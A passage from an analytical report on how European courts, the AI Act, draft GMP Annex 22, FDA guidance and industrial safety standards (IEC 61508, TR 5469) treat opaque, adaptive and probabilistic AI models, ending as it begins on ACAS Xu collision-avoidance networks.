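The wording partly supports each side. The Court put "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems", as if they were the same, which favours Rotenberg. The directive also says that the police units must *set* the criteria, and it is hard to argue that a unit has set the weights of a network that learned them from data. But the Court then described the excluded systems as capable of changing themselves without human intervention or review, a description that would be pointless if the Court meant all machine learning. That paragraph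 of the judgment relies on the opinion of the Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule. According to *A cautious green light for technology-driven mass surveillance*, he wanted to exclude "at least some" machine-learning systems because they lacked transparency.

Thönnes's reading seems better. The broad reading would exclude a ten-line scorecard if a computer had worked out the points, even though an officer, a passenger and a judge could all follow it, so the exclusion would protect nobody's right to a remedy. Most deep networks would still be hard to defend under Thönnes's reading, because paragraph 195 applies almost as well to a frozen network as to an adaptive one. But the Court wrote only that it "might" be impossible to understand a match and that the technology "may" deprive people of a remedy, so a police unit with a frozen network could try to show that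 neither is true of its own system.

Officials could also use machine learning to suggest screening criteria without using it to screen passengers. A program could search old cases for patterns and suggest, for example, that late booking on a certain route is a warning sign. Officers could then examine the suggestion and either reject it or write it down as a rule, so the criteria in use would be readable and approved. Thönnes reads the judgment as limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop criteria, so even this approach may be open to challenge, but it meets the Court's stated concerns well.

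### Wrong matches and the people who review them

Excluding self-learning systems does not make screening accurate. Biltgen reports that in 2018 and 2019, five out of six people the automated processing identified were wrong matches. The CJEU accepted that the scheme essentially depends on the officers who check the results.

Thönnes and Vavoula point out that a high rate of wrong matches is almost mathematically certain when a system looks for very few people among hundreds of millions. If 100 of every 10 million passengers are serious criminals, a model that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 of the others will flag about 10,000 innocent people, so more than 99% of its matches will be wrong. To reduce the share of wrong matches to five in six, it would have to flag only about 1 in 22,000 innocent passengers. The Court did not say how many wrong matches would make the scheme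 disproportionate.

An adaptive model might reduce these errors faster than a periodic review could. Gerards notes that an algorithm unable to adapt to new data would quickly lose relevance, and that many systems keep learning for this reason. But learning in use can also make errors worse. If a model flags one group more often, officers will search that group more often and find more offenders in it, and learning from those results will reinforce the model's flagging.

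Both articles give reasons to doubt that human review can prevent discrimination. Gerards observes that officers who set criteria from their own experience may also rely on stereotypes, and that their profiles are not necessarily more accurate or transparent than an algorithm's. Thönnes and Vavoula cite research on *selective adherence*, the tendency to accept an algorithm's advice when it agrees with one's existing prejudices. An officer with thousands of wrong matches to clear might dismiss most of them quickly but look more closely at passengers from a minority he already distrusts. The clinicians who followed biased AI advice despite seeing explanations are another reason to doubt human review.

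Gerards has more confidence in the procedural safeguards, such as written criteria for the reviewers, records of every step, and access for supervisors and courts. These are auditability requirements, and they can expose a pattern that no individual officer would notice. National units have been slow to settle how to apply the judgment. In March 2025, nearly three years after the ruling, the board of Europe's data protection authorities issued a second statement on how the units should adapt (EDPB, 2025).

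### What an explanation must contain

The CJEU returned to the subject in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that an Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, known as CK, because of a credit assessment that the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had produced automatically. CK asked the agency how it had produced the assessment.

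She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The CJEU had already ruled in a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise the agency could say it had decided nothing, and the lender could say it did not know how the score worked.

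According to Biltgen, the information CK received suggested her credit rating was particularly high. This was hard to reconcile with the conclusion that she could not afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information was false, which would make it an unfaithful explanation.

In its judgment of 27 February 2025, case C-203/22, the CJEU held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it *actually applied* to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

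An agency can give that kind of explanation even for an opaque model, by running it on altered records. The opaque credit model in the American example refused an applicant with a late payment, high use of credit and a short history. It would still have refused her if only one of these had been better, but would have approved her if any two had been. This explanation is precise and true, and nobody has to decide how to divide a joint effect between two factors. However, it gives much less insight into why the model treats those factors as it does.

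The judgment therefore does not exclude frozen opaque models, but it creates difficulties for an agency whose model keeps changing. The agency has to run the altered records through the same version that made the decision, and if it did not keep that version, it can no longer find out what would have changed the result.

### When the method is a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that an agency must still give information it considers secret to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the agency's interest against the person's and decides how much she may see. National law may not replace this weighing with a rule that trade secrets always come first.

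The three judgments handle secrecy differently. In passenger screening, the authorities can withhold the criteria from the passenger during the administrative stage, as long as she can understand how they work well enough to decide whether to sue. The Conseil set a stricter rule, under which an authority may not let an algorithm decide alone if disclosing how it works would reveal a secret that French law protects. In the credit case, secrecy is one of the interests a judge must weigh.

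A judge can overcome secrecy by ordering disclosure, but disclosure doesn't make an opaque model understandable. If Dun & Bradstreet had used a deep network and handed over every weight, the court still might not have known why CK was refused. The court could appoint an expert to test the model on altered records, as an auditor would, but the expert would need the model itself, not just a description of it.

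### The AI Act's version

The EU's AI Act of 2024 pursues many of the same aims through rules for *high-risk* systems. These include systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, along with several police uses. Articles 12 to 15 concern the system's design, so they apply mainly to its developer. Article 86 gives the person affected a right to an explanation from the organisation that used the system.

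The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards that developers can use to check whether their systems meet the design duties. The most relevant is the draft prEN 18229. Its first part covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and its second covers accuracy and robustness. Separate drafts cover logging (prEN ISO/IEC 24970) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282). Following a standard is voluntary, but once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers.

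| Article | Duty | Draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime | prEN 18229-1, prEN ISO/IEC 24970 |
| 13 | Users can interpret the output and use it appropriately | prEN 18229-1 |
| 14 | People can oversee the system, override it and stop it | prEN 18229-1 |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are appropriate to the purpose | prEN 18229-2, prEN 18282 |
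| 86 | The person affected gets a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | None |

The presumption covers only the design duties, so a bank can't use a standard to determine whether it has satisfied Article 86. The article's right to an explanation also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one, and the GDPR largely does for fully automated credit decisions. Article 86 adds most when a person makes the final decision with help from a high-risk system.

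Some of the duties are weaker than they look. Article 12 requires a system to be *capable* of logging, but does not require a record of every decision. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so the logs may be gone if someone contests a decision after a year, unless another law requires longer storage. Article 15 does not define "appropriate" accuracy, so someone still has to choose a threshold for each use.

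The Act also differs from the two courts on self-learning systems. Article 15 expressly provides for systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, and requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later learning. Changes that the developer specified in advance and the original assessment covered do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not need a new assessment. The courts wanted people to set the criteria beforehand, whereas the Act can accept a system that changes in ways people have planned. The Act therefore does not exclude adaptive models as a type, whereas the EU's text on AI in drug manufacturing does. A police unit could have a system that meets the Act's design duties and still breach the passenger directive.

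Most of the duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law passed that year postponed them, partly because the standards were late. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The GDPR and the court rulings apply in the meantime.

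## Drug manufacturing in Europe: only static and deterministic models

European regulators have proposed tighter limits on AI in drug manufacturing than the courts set for passenger screening. For the most sensitive decisions, they want to exclude models that keep learning in use and models that might give different outputs for the same input.

The proposal is a draft annex to the EU's rules on *good manufacturing practice* (GMP), which govern how companies make and check medicines. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), whose members include regulators outside the EU. The six-page draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, came out in July 2025. It would affect companies well beyond Europe, because those that export medicines to the EU are expected to meet EU GMP (Drapeau, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical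 GMP*, 2026).

### Which models the draft admits

The draft applies to models that learned from data and are used in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only static models with deterministic output for these applications. A company may use a language model in non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

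| Model | Static? | Deterministic? | Critical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, trained once and frozen | Yes | Yes | Allowed if it passes the tests |
| Neural network that keeps learning in use | No | Only until its next update | Excluded |
| Frozen language model that draws words at random | Yes | No | Excluded |
| Frozen language model that always picks the likeliest word | Yes | In principle | Excluded by name |

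The draft does not exclude opaque models, so a deep network is acceptable. A model that outputs a probability, such as a 93% chance that a tablet is cracked, counts as deterministic if it always gives the same probability for the same image.

The drafters present the exclusion of language models as a consequence of requiring models to be static and deterministic. But a frozen language model that always picks the most likely word could in principle meet both requirements, although exact repetition is hard to achieve in practice. The drafters also don't say what hazard determinism guards against, so it is difficult to judge whether the requirement works.

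### Testing a tablet inspection system

Suppose a company wants to replace the people who inspect its tablets with a camera and a frozen neural network that accepts or rejects each tablet. Someone who knows the process well must first describe all the common and rare inputs the system will receive. These might include images of every colour and shape of tablet, of tablets lying on their edge, and images taken through a dusty lens or under a fading lamp.

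The company then divides the inputs into subgroups, for example by production line and type of defect, because a good average can hide poor results on a rare defect. Each subgroup needs enough test data for "adequate statistical confidence", but the draft gives no figure. If the company wants 95% confidence that the system misses at most 1% of tablets with a given defect, it must test about 300 such tablets without a miss, according to the rule of three. Three defects and two production lines make six subgroups, so the company needs about 1,800 defective tablets.

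Examples of rare defects may be hard to find. If one tablet in 100,000 has a certain crack, the company would have to make about 30 million tablets to collect 300 with that crack. It could crack some on purpose, but the draft advises against generated test data, and it is unclear whether deliberately cracked tablets would count as generated data.

### No worse than the process it replaces

The company has to choose its performance measures and the required scores before testing. As with the pneumonia rules, overall accuracy would be misleading, because a system could score well by accepting almost every tablet. Better measures are *sensitivity*, the share of defective tablets that the system rejects, and *specificity*, the share of good tablets that it accepts.

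The required scores must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. This sounds simple, but consider these invented results:

| | Inspectors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Chipped tablets rejected | 85% | 97% |
| Cracked tablets rejected | 70% | 64% |
| Good tablets accepted | 98% | 99% |

If chips and cracks are equally common, the model catches more defects overall than the old process but lets more cracked tablets through. The draft allows different criteria for different subgroups but doesn't specify whether the model has to match the old process in each one. If cracks are more dangerous to patients than chips, patients are protected only if the model has to match the old process on each type of defect.

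The company also needs to know how well its inspectors perform, which Drapeau believes most organisations have never measured. It could mix known defective tablets into the inspectors' work and count how many they find. Even then, small tests give imprecise comparisons. If the inspectors and the model each catch 85% of their own separate sets of 300 defective tablets, the margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points, so the model could still be several points worse.

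The criterion also makes the existing process the minimum standard. A company with careless inspectors can meet it with a mediocre model.

### Test data that the developers have never seen

A model can score well on tablets in its training data and fail on new ones. The company must therefore either collect its test data after training or set the data aside before training. If it sets data aside, the developers must never have access to them, the system that stores them must log every access, and there must be no copies elsewhere. The logistic regression in the 1997 pneumonia study would have failed this requirement, because its developers had used the test cases to choose variables.

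The rule also applies to the tablets themselves. The company generally needs different tablets for the final test, because a new photograph of a cracked tablet from the training set is not really a new case.

The company also has to record how many times it has used the test data. If an inadequate model has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck on each attempt, and the company retrains it after every failure, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The draft doesn't limit the number of attempts, but the record lets an inspector see how many it took to pass.

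### Reasons, doubtful cases and later changes

A model can pass a test for the wrong reason. If most of the photographs of cracked tablets came from one production line, it may have learned to recognise that line's lighting rather than the cracks. During testing, the system should therefore record which features contributed to each decision, using tools such as SHAP, LIME or heat maps where applicable. Someone must review these features before the company approves the test results.

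The reviewer can look for patterns across many cases, as with the heat maps of misdiagnosed patients. However, the draft does not require anyone to check that the heat maps accurately show how the network reached its decisions.

The draft also recommends a confidence threshold, and suggests that the company consider letting the model answer "undecided" when its confidence is very low. A simple version would be:

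> defect score of 0.9 or more: reject
> defect score of 0.01 or less: accept
> anything in between: undecided, and a person inspects the tablet

A wider middle band catches more of the model's errors but creates more work for human inspectors. On a line that makes a million tablets a day, a band containing 0.5% of them would send inspectors 5,000 a day. The company also has to decide how to count these tablets in the test results. If it leaves them out, a model could reach perfect sensitivity by leaving every difficult tablet undecided. The draft does not address this, so the company should include a limit on undecided tablets in its acceptance criteria.

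A threshold helps only if the model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. A network may be very confident about a tablet with a new coating unlike anything in its training data. The rules for operation are meant to catch this. If the model, the process or the tablets change, the company must assess whether to repeat the tests. It must also monitor whether the images still resemble those it originally described, for example by tracking their average brightness.

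Monitoring the model's performance takes more work, because a crack the system missed won't appear in its records. Someone has to keep inspecting a sample of the accepted tablets.

### Does determinism protect patients?

Determinism lets an investigator replay a stored decision and prevents an operator from overturning a rejection by rerunning the same image.

On a tablet line, however, inputs are almost never identical. Two photographs of the same tablet differ slightly in position and brightness, and a deterministic network may accept one and reject the other. To prevent this, the model also needs to be robust, meaning that such small differences don't change its decision.

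Nor is determinism necessary for a valid estimate of the error rate. If f makes random draws r, the rate is an average over those draws as well as over the tablets:

> error rate = the probability, over tablets (x, y) and draws r, that f(x, r) ≠ y

Running the model once on each tablet in a random sample covers both the variation between tablets and the randomness in the model's draws, so the rule of three still applies, provided the model makes its draws the same way during use.

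Determinism doesn't prevent consistent errors either. The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes one in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug company built an AI tool to rate the risk of *deviations* (departures from the manufacturing procedure). Each rating looked reasonable, and the company's quality team approved them all. A periodic review then found that the tool had never rated a deviation from one site above medium, although some should have been high.

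The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the site in question did packaging. When the input lacked words from its training data, such as "sterile", the tool gave a low or medium rating. The draft's other controls could have helped where repeatable output would not, because they require the company to describe the expected inputs, test relevant subgroups and check that later inputs still match the description. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

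Drapeau points out that drug companies already validate processes that vary. For example, a cell-based potency assay measures a medicine's strength by its effect on living cells, with results that differ from run to run. Companies establish how much the assay varies, set acceptance limits and monitor it. In his view, validation depends on continuity, meaning that the system in use must remain similar enough to the one tested for the test results still to apply.

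This argument supports excluding adaptive models much more than it supports excluding probabilistic ones. Each time an adaptive model updates itself, it becomes a model that nobody has tested. A frozen model that draws from fixed probabilities does not change in this way. If the company records those draws, investigators can often replay its decisions too. (Freezing a model has its own cost when it needs an urgent fix.)

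### Why language models are still difficult to admit

Drapeau identifies four of the draft's controls that are hard to apply to language models:

- **Independent test data.** A company usually can't inspect the text that the vendor used for training, so it can't show that its test documents were not included.
- **Recorded reasons.** A model that explains its decision is producing more text, which may not be faithful.
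- **Confidence.** The probability that a model gives to its next word is not the probability that its statement is true. It can state a falsehood with high confidence, and no threshold will stop it.
- **Control of changes.** If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor may change its weights, instructions or safety filters, and the company may not find out.

Making the model deterministic would not solve any of these problems. They are better reasons for caution than the one in the draft, and they apply to some language models more than others.

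Drapeau's claim that the independence of test data is unprovable for these models seems too strong. The draft allows companies to collect test data after training has ended, so a manufacturer could test a frozen model on deviation reports written since then. The training data may have included similar reports, but the test is still fair if the reports the model processes in use resemble the training data just as closely. The company must know when training stopped and that nobody has changed the model since, which is easier if it runs the model on its own computers.

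The confidence problem also depends on the task. If a language model only rates deviations as low, medium or high risk, the company can measure how often it is right at each level of confidence, as with any other classifier. There is no equally simple check for a written investigation report.

Drapeau proposes testing the person and the model together. He compares this to an aseptic process simulation, in which operators run a sterile production process with a growth medium in place of the medicine. That test can reveal failures in either the equipment or the operators' technique. For a language model, reviewers working under realistic time pressure would have to detect fabricated references, altered facts and unsupported claims about causes. A pass would apply only to the person, system, version and task tested.

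Such a test would reveal much more than a certificate from an AI training course. But Drapeau acknowledges that checking finished text is harder than watching a physical process, and that automation bias makes it even harder.

### The consultation and the workshop

The public consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online. Paris reports in *European GMP Regulations* (2026) that many stakeholders argued the annex should not categorically prohibit particular technologies, and preferred to judge each use by its risks and controls.

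EMA is considering having companies assess a model's effect on patients and products, and how to reduce the risks, instead of asking whether the model is deterministic. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, said the drafting group would decide whether the text could change (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*).

On 30 June and 1 July 2026, EMA held a workshop on possible safeguards, including *guardrails*, which are controls that prevent, detect or contain a model's errors. According to its *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), EMA asked experts how reliably guardrails stop fabricated data, what should happen when they fail, and what evidence would justify relying on them. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. If so, the final annex could keep an exclusion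 rule for those decisions and treat variable output as a weighted criterion elsewhere.

EMA invited academics, other regulators and industry experts, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigns all six topics to speakers from industry associations, whose members have an interest in looser rules. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in a closed session on the second day.

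In early November 2026, Annex 22 was still a consultation draft, so the exclusion remained a proposal. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the European Commission. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, list early 2027 for publication.

### The FDA judges each use

The FDA has not proposed to exclude any type of model from drug manufacturing. Its 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company has to establish the model's *credibility* (justified trust in its performance) for a particular *context of use*.

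The process has seven steps. The company defines the question the model will help answer and the model's role, then assesses the risk. It plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Riskier models have to meet stricter performance criteria.

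In one of the FDA's examples, a camera system checks how full every vial of an injectable drug is. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequences are serious. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, so the model has little influence on the decision to release the batch. The FDA rates the overall risk as medium. Without the sampling, the model would have more influence and the risk would be higher.

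This rating assumes that the sample would catch the model's mistakes. Suppose 1% of the vials in a large batch are underfilled and the model misses them all. A random sample of 20 vials has about an 18% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling works well for detecting a fault that affects most of a batch, but the camera is there partly to find the occasional bad vial.

The FDA's approach can admit a probabilistic model that the European draft would exclude, but it makes the outcome harder for companies to predict. A company can tell from the European draft that it would not be allowed to use a language model for a critical decision. Under the FDA's guidance, it has to make a case for the model and may need to discuss it with the agency. The FDA and EMA already agree on some general principles, including a risk-based approach and a clear context of use, which they set out in the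 jointly developed *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*.

### AI-written records that nobody checked

The FDA is flexible about models but still requires companies to review their output. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a small Michigan manufacturer of homeopathic products. The company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records, and had failed to review them properly. It had also distributed products without process validation, which establishes that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended result. The company told inspectors it didn't know the law required this because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

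Besides the problems with AI, the inspectors found insects and filth in the facility, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The letter therefore provides little evidence about how well AI works in a competent company.

The FDA places responsibility with the company's quality unit. If the company resumes production, an authorised person in that unit must review and clear any AI output it uses for GMP work. The European draft would probably bar a language model from writing product specifications because they directly affect quality, while the FDA allows it with human review.

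It is unclear how thorough that review must be. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) suggests that reviewers could check less as a tool proves more reliable, but notes that quality staff have little reason to do so while they may be held responsible for mistakes. The European draft explicitly allows a similar trade-off. A company may test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but it must then monitor that person's performance and keep records, and may have to check every output.

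Reading every document might not have saved the Michigan company, because a reviewer who didn't know that process validation was compulsory would not have noticed that it was missing.

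## Industrial safety standards: sorting AI techniques into permitted classes

The European draft for drug manufacturing excludes certain models from critical work. Engineers who design emergency stops, shutdown valves and other industrial safety systems are developing a more flexible approach. Whether they can use a model depends on how well they can show it is safe and on what would happen if it failed.

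The main industrial safety standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers *functional safety*, the part of a machine's safety that depends on a protective system working correctly. Slides from the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2024) give the example of a pressure vessel. Sensors measure the pressure, and a controller closes a shutdown valve if the pressure gets too high. This is a *safety function*, and designers use a hazard and risk analysis to decide how reliable it has to be.

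### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a maximum failure rate:

| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

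These limits suit parts that fail at random, such as a relay that wears out. Software doesn't wear out, but a design fault causes *systematic* failures, which happen every time the same conditions occur and stop only when the design is changed. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) explains that the standard has designers calculate a failure probability for random faults but requires them to follow prescribed methods to avoid systematic ones.

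Neural networks don't fit well into the division between systematic and random failures. A frozen network that misses a man in a grey coat against a grey wall will miss him every time it gets that image, so the failure is systematic. But because the network is opaque, engineers can usually only estimate how often such mistakes happen, as they do for random failures.

### What the 2010 edition says about AI

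The second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, lists software techniques and rates each one for every safety integrity level (SIL). According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, the standard makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" at higher levels.

This summary is broader than the entry itself, which reads "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The entry concerns AI that corrects faults in a running system, so it does not describe a network that detects people near a machine. A designer can still use a technique marked "not recommended" by justifying it and getting the safety assessor to agree, so the entry works as a heavily weighted criterion rather than a ban.

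The third edition instead sorts software into "technology classes", which the IEC lists among its significant technical changes. According to the draft scope from BSI, the British standards body, the standard applies to class I, and to class II when combined with extra requirements from a separate document, TS 22440. Under the draft, SILs can also apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A buyer should therefore be careful with a claim that a neural network runs on a SIL 3 computer, because the SIL may cover only the computer.

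The committees have said they are reviewing the fault-correction entry, but not whether they will keep it. The IEC registered the final text of the software part on 1 June 2026 and planned to circulate it for approval on 24 August.

### Three classes and four levels of use

The classes come from TR 5469, which ISO and the IEC published in January 2024 as *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*. It is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards later adopted the text unchanged.

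- Class I: developers can build and review the technology using existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- Class III: nobody yet knows of a set of methods that would do so.

A model's class depends on whether people can analyse and verify what it learned, not on its type. For example, an engineer might use data to learn the rule "stop the motor if it is above 90°C and still heating up", then check the rule against what is known about the motor. TR 5469 allows developers to treat such a model as class I. People usually can't verify a deep network this way, so it is more likely to be in class II or III. Interpretable models therefore have an advantage, but the scheme doesn't exclude opaque ones.

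TR 5469 also sorts uses into levels, and the combination of class and level determines what a developer can do:

| Level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety system, either making decisions (A1) or in a supporting role such as diagnosis (A2) | Existing standards | Existing standards plus extra methods | No known way |
| B | Helps only to develop the safety system, which may (B1) or may not (B2) then make automatic decisions | Existing standards | Existing standards plus extra methods | No known way |
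| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Existing standards plus extra methods | No known way |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

A model may keep learning in use only at level D.

Level C is easy to overlook because the AI program can affect safety without touching the safety equipment. Suppose a program controls the pressure vessel, and a separate shutdown valve fails 1 time in 1,000 when needed. If the pressure gets too high once in ten years, the valve will fail to stop it about once in 10,000 years. If the program works the vessel harder and the pressure gets too high every year, the valve will fail to stop it about once in 1,000 years, which is ten times as often.

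*Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, explains that TS 22440 is meant to turn this advice into requirements. Experts in AI and in functional safety are writing it together, according to BSI. It was still unpublished in October 2026. The comment period for the draft of part 3, which contains examples, had closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC. If the new edition of IEC 61508 comes out first, it will refer developers of class II systems to an unfinished document.

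### A camera network as the only protection

One of the examples in TR 5469 is a driverless vehicle that carries materials around a warehouse. A neural network estimates how far away everything is from camera images. Conventional software turns the result into a three-dimensional view and stops the vehicle if anything is too close. The network is at level A1 because the decision to stop depends on its output, and TR 5469 puts it in class II.

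The same kind of network could protect workers from a robot arm fixed to a factory floor. Suppose it is the only protection, a worker comes within reach of the arm about once an hour, and the risk analysis calls for SIL 2. The limit is then one dangerous failure per million hours. Strictly, this limit applies to random hardware faults, but it is also a sensible target for the network. To meet it, the network could miss a worker at most once in a million approaches.

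By the rule of three, the company would need about 3 million test cases without a miss to support that figure. Collecting them at a single robot would take more than 340 years. A company with 1,000 similar robots could do it in about four months if conditions were alike at all of them. TR 5469 suggests including rare but dangerous situations more often in the test data, which would help with cases such as a worker crouching behind a pallet. But the company would then have to correct for the altered mix before estimating the overall failure rate.

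Under the scheme, the company can use a frozen class II network in this role if it has the necessary extra evidence. It can't use a class III network or one that keeps learning.

### Adding a light curtain

A *light curtain* is a row of light beams across an opening. If anything breaks a beam, the machine stops. Engineers can build and verify one using existing standards because it only has to detect a broken beam, not recognise a person.

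Suppose the company puts a light curtain around the robot and wires it directly to the motor's power supply. The network can now only slow the robot down or stop it earlier. Two things follow, however badly the network performs:

> chance of missing a worker ≤ chance that the curtain misses the worker
>
> number of needless stops ≥ number of needless stops the curtain causes

The first line is why the network needs so much less evidence. If the curtain meets SIL 2 by itself, the company no longer has to show how often the network misses people. The network can move to level D, where even a class III model or one that keeps learning is acceptable. This requires that the network cannot disable or delay the curtain, and that the curtain is far enough away for the robot to stop from full speed before a person reaches it. If the robot takes half a second to stop, someone walking at 1.6 metres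 a second will cover 0.8 metres, so the curtain must be at least that far beyond the arm's reach.

The second line shows the drawback of a curtain at that distance, which also stops the robot for people who were never going to get close to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that workers cross the beams 40 times in an eight-hour shift, mostly to fetch parts, and only two of these crossings bring anyone within reach of the arm. The other 38 stop the robot needlessly. If each stop lasts 30 seconds, the robot loses 19 minutes, or about 4% of the shift. Suppose also that the network by itself would cause three false alarms.

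| Arrangement | Level | Models allowed | Needless stops per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network alone decides when to stop | A1 | Classes I and II, frozen | 3 |
| The curtain always stops the robot, and the network can only slow it or stop it earlier | D | Any | At least 38 |
| The network can overrule the curtain | A1 | Classes I and II, frozen | At most 3 |

In the last arrangement, the robot would stop only if both the network and the curtain triggered a stop. The network could then let harmless crossings through, but the curtain would not protect a worker whom the network missed. This is no safer than using the network alone, and the company would again need all the evidence for level A1.

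TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned model so much that the system behaves like the limiter, which removes the benefit of using the model. It also describes more sophisticated limits, which use a mathematical model of how the machine moves to work out when the machine can still be brought to safety. These restrict the learned model less but take more work to verify.

The company might do better to move the parts rack outside the curtain, which would remove most of the crossings without any AI. This also fits IEC 61508, which puts inherently safe design before protective devices.

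### When is the second channel independent enough?

A light curtain has its own sensors, so it works without checking whether the network's output is correct. Other safety channels monitor the AI itself, which is harder because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong output.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes such a monitor for cars. ISO 26262, the automotive counterpart of IEC 61508, has levels from A to D, with D the strictest. The proposal pairs a complex AI component that performs a level D function with a simpler monitor that engineers can verify to level B, and a verified way of bringing the car to a safe state. This could catch many failures, but the AI would still have to meet level B. Under ISO 26262, when a level D requirement is divided between two independent components and one meets level B, the other must too. The AI would be exempt from safety requirements only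 if the monitor met level D, just as the camera network is exempt only if the light curtain meets the full SIL.

Using a second neural network as the safety channel is riskier still. If each network misses 1 person in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1 person in 10,000. But if they learned from similar images and the second misses half of the people the first misses, both will miss 1 in 200. TR 5469 therefore recommends using different teams, training data, sensors and hardware, and asks developers to show that the networks don't fail for the same reasons.

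A human supervisor is another option, but TR 5469 cautions that people can add risks. It gives the example of a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road. He can't see why his automated car is going so slowly, so he takes over.

### Who decides the class and the level?

The scheme's main strength is that it classifies a model by what its developer can show about it in a particular role. A network in class III today could move to class II if someone finds a good way to verify it, for example with proofs like those researchers have produced for an aircraft collision avoidance network. A ban on neural networks would need rewriting each time this happened.

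Both decisions require a lot of judgement, which is a weakness. To justify class II, a developer lists the properties the model needs, such as robustness to poor lighting, and identifies methods and acceptance criteria for each. For the warehouse vehicle, TR 5469 shows part of this analysis for one property, whether engineers can verify the network's performance. The criteria include test plans, independently reviewed results and a rule for when to stop testing, but no maximum acceptable error rate. TR 5469 then says the same analysis applies to the other properties and concludes that the network is in class II. A stricter assessor could use the same evidence to choose class III, which would keep the network out of the safety function.

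The boundary between levels C and D can matter just as much. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows operators the result to improve their awareness of the situation. The paper puts the AI at level D because a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of it, and notes that this level allows the model to keep updating itself. But if operators act on the predictions, for example by ventilating a room, they change how often the shutdown system has to act, and TR 5469 gives this kind of effect as an example of level C. At level C, the model could not keep updating itself, and a class III model would not be acceptable.

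Developers have an interest in a more lenient classification. IEC 61508 partly guards against this by requiring assessors to be more independent at higher SILs, up to a separate organisation for the highest. But independent assessors can still disagree. The committees could measure how often by giving several assessors the same technical file and comparing the classes and levels they choose. TR 5469 doesn't report any such trial.

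## Aircraft collision avoidance: properties proved of a neural network

The strongest evidence that a neural network is safe would be a mathematical proof. Researchers have often tried to provide one for an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype suits this work because its networks are small and each input has a clear meaning, such as the distance to another aircraft. Researchers have proved several exact properties of these networks, but have also found encounters in which an aircraft following the networks' advice has a near collision.

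### From a lookup table to 45 networks

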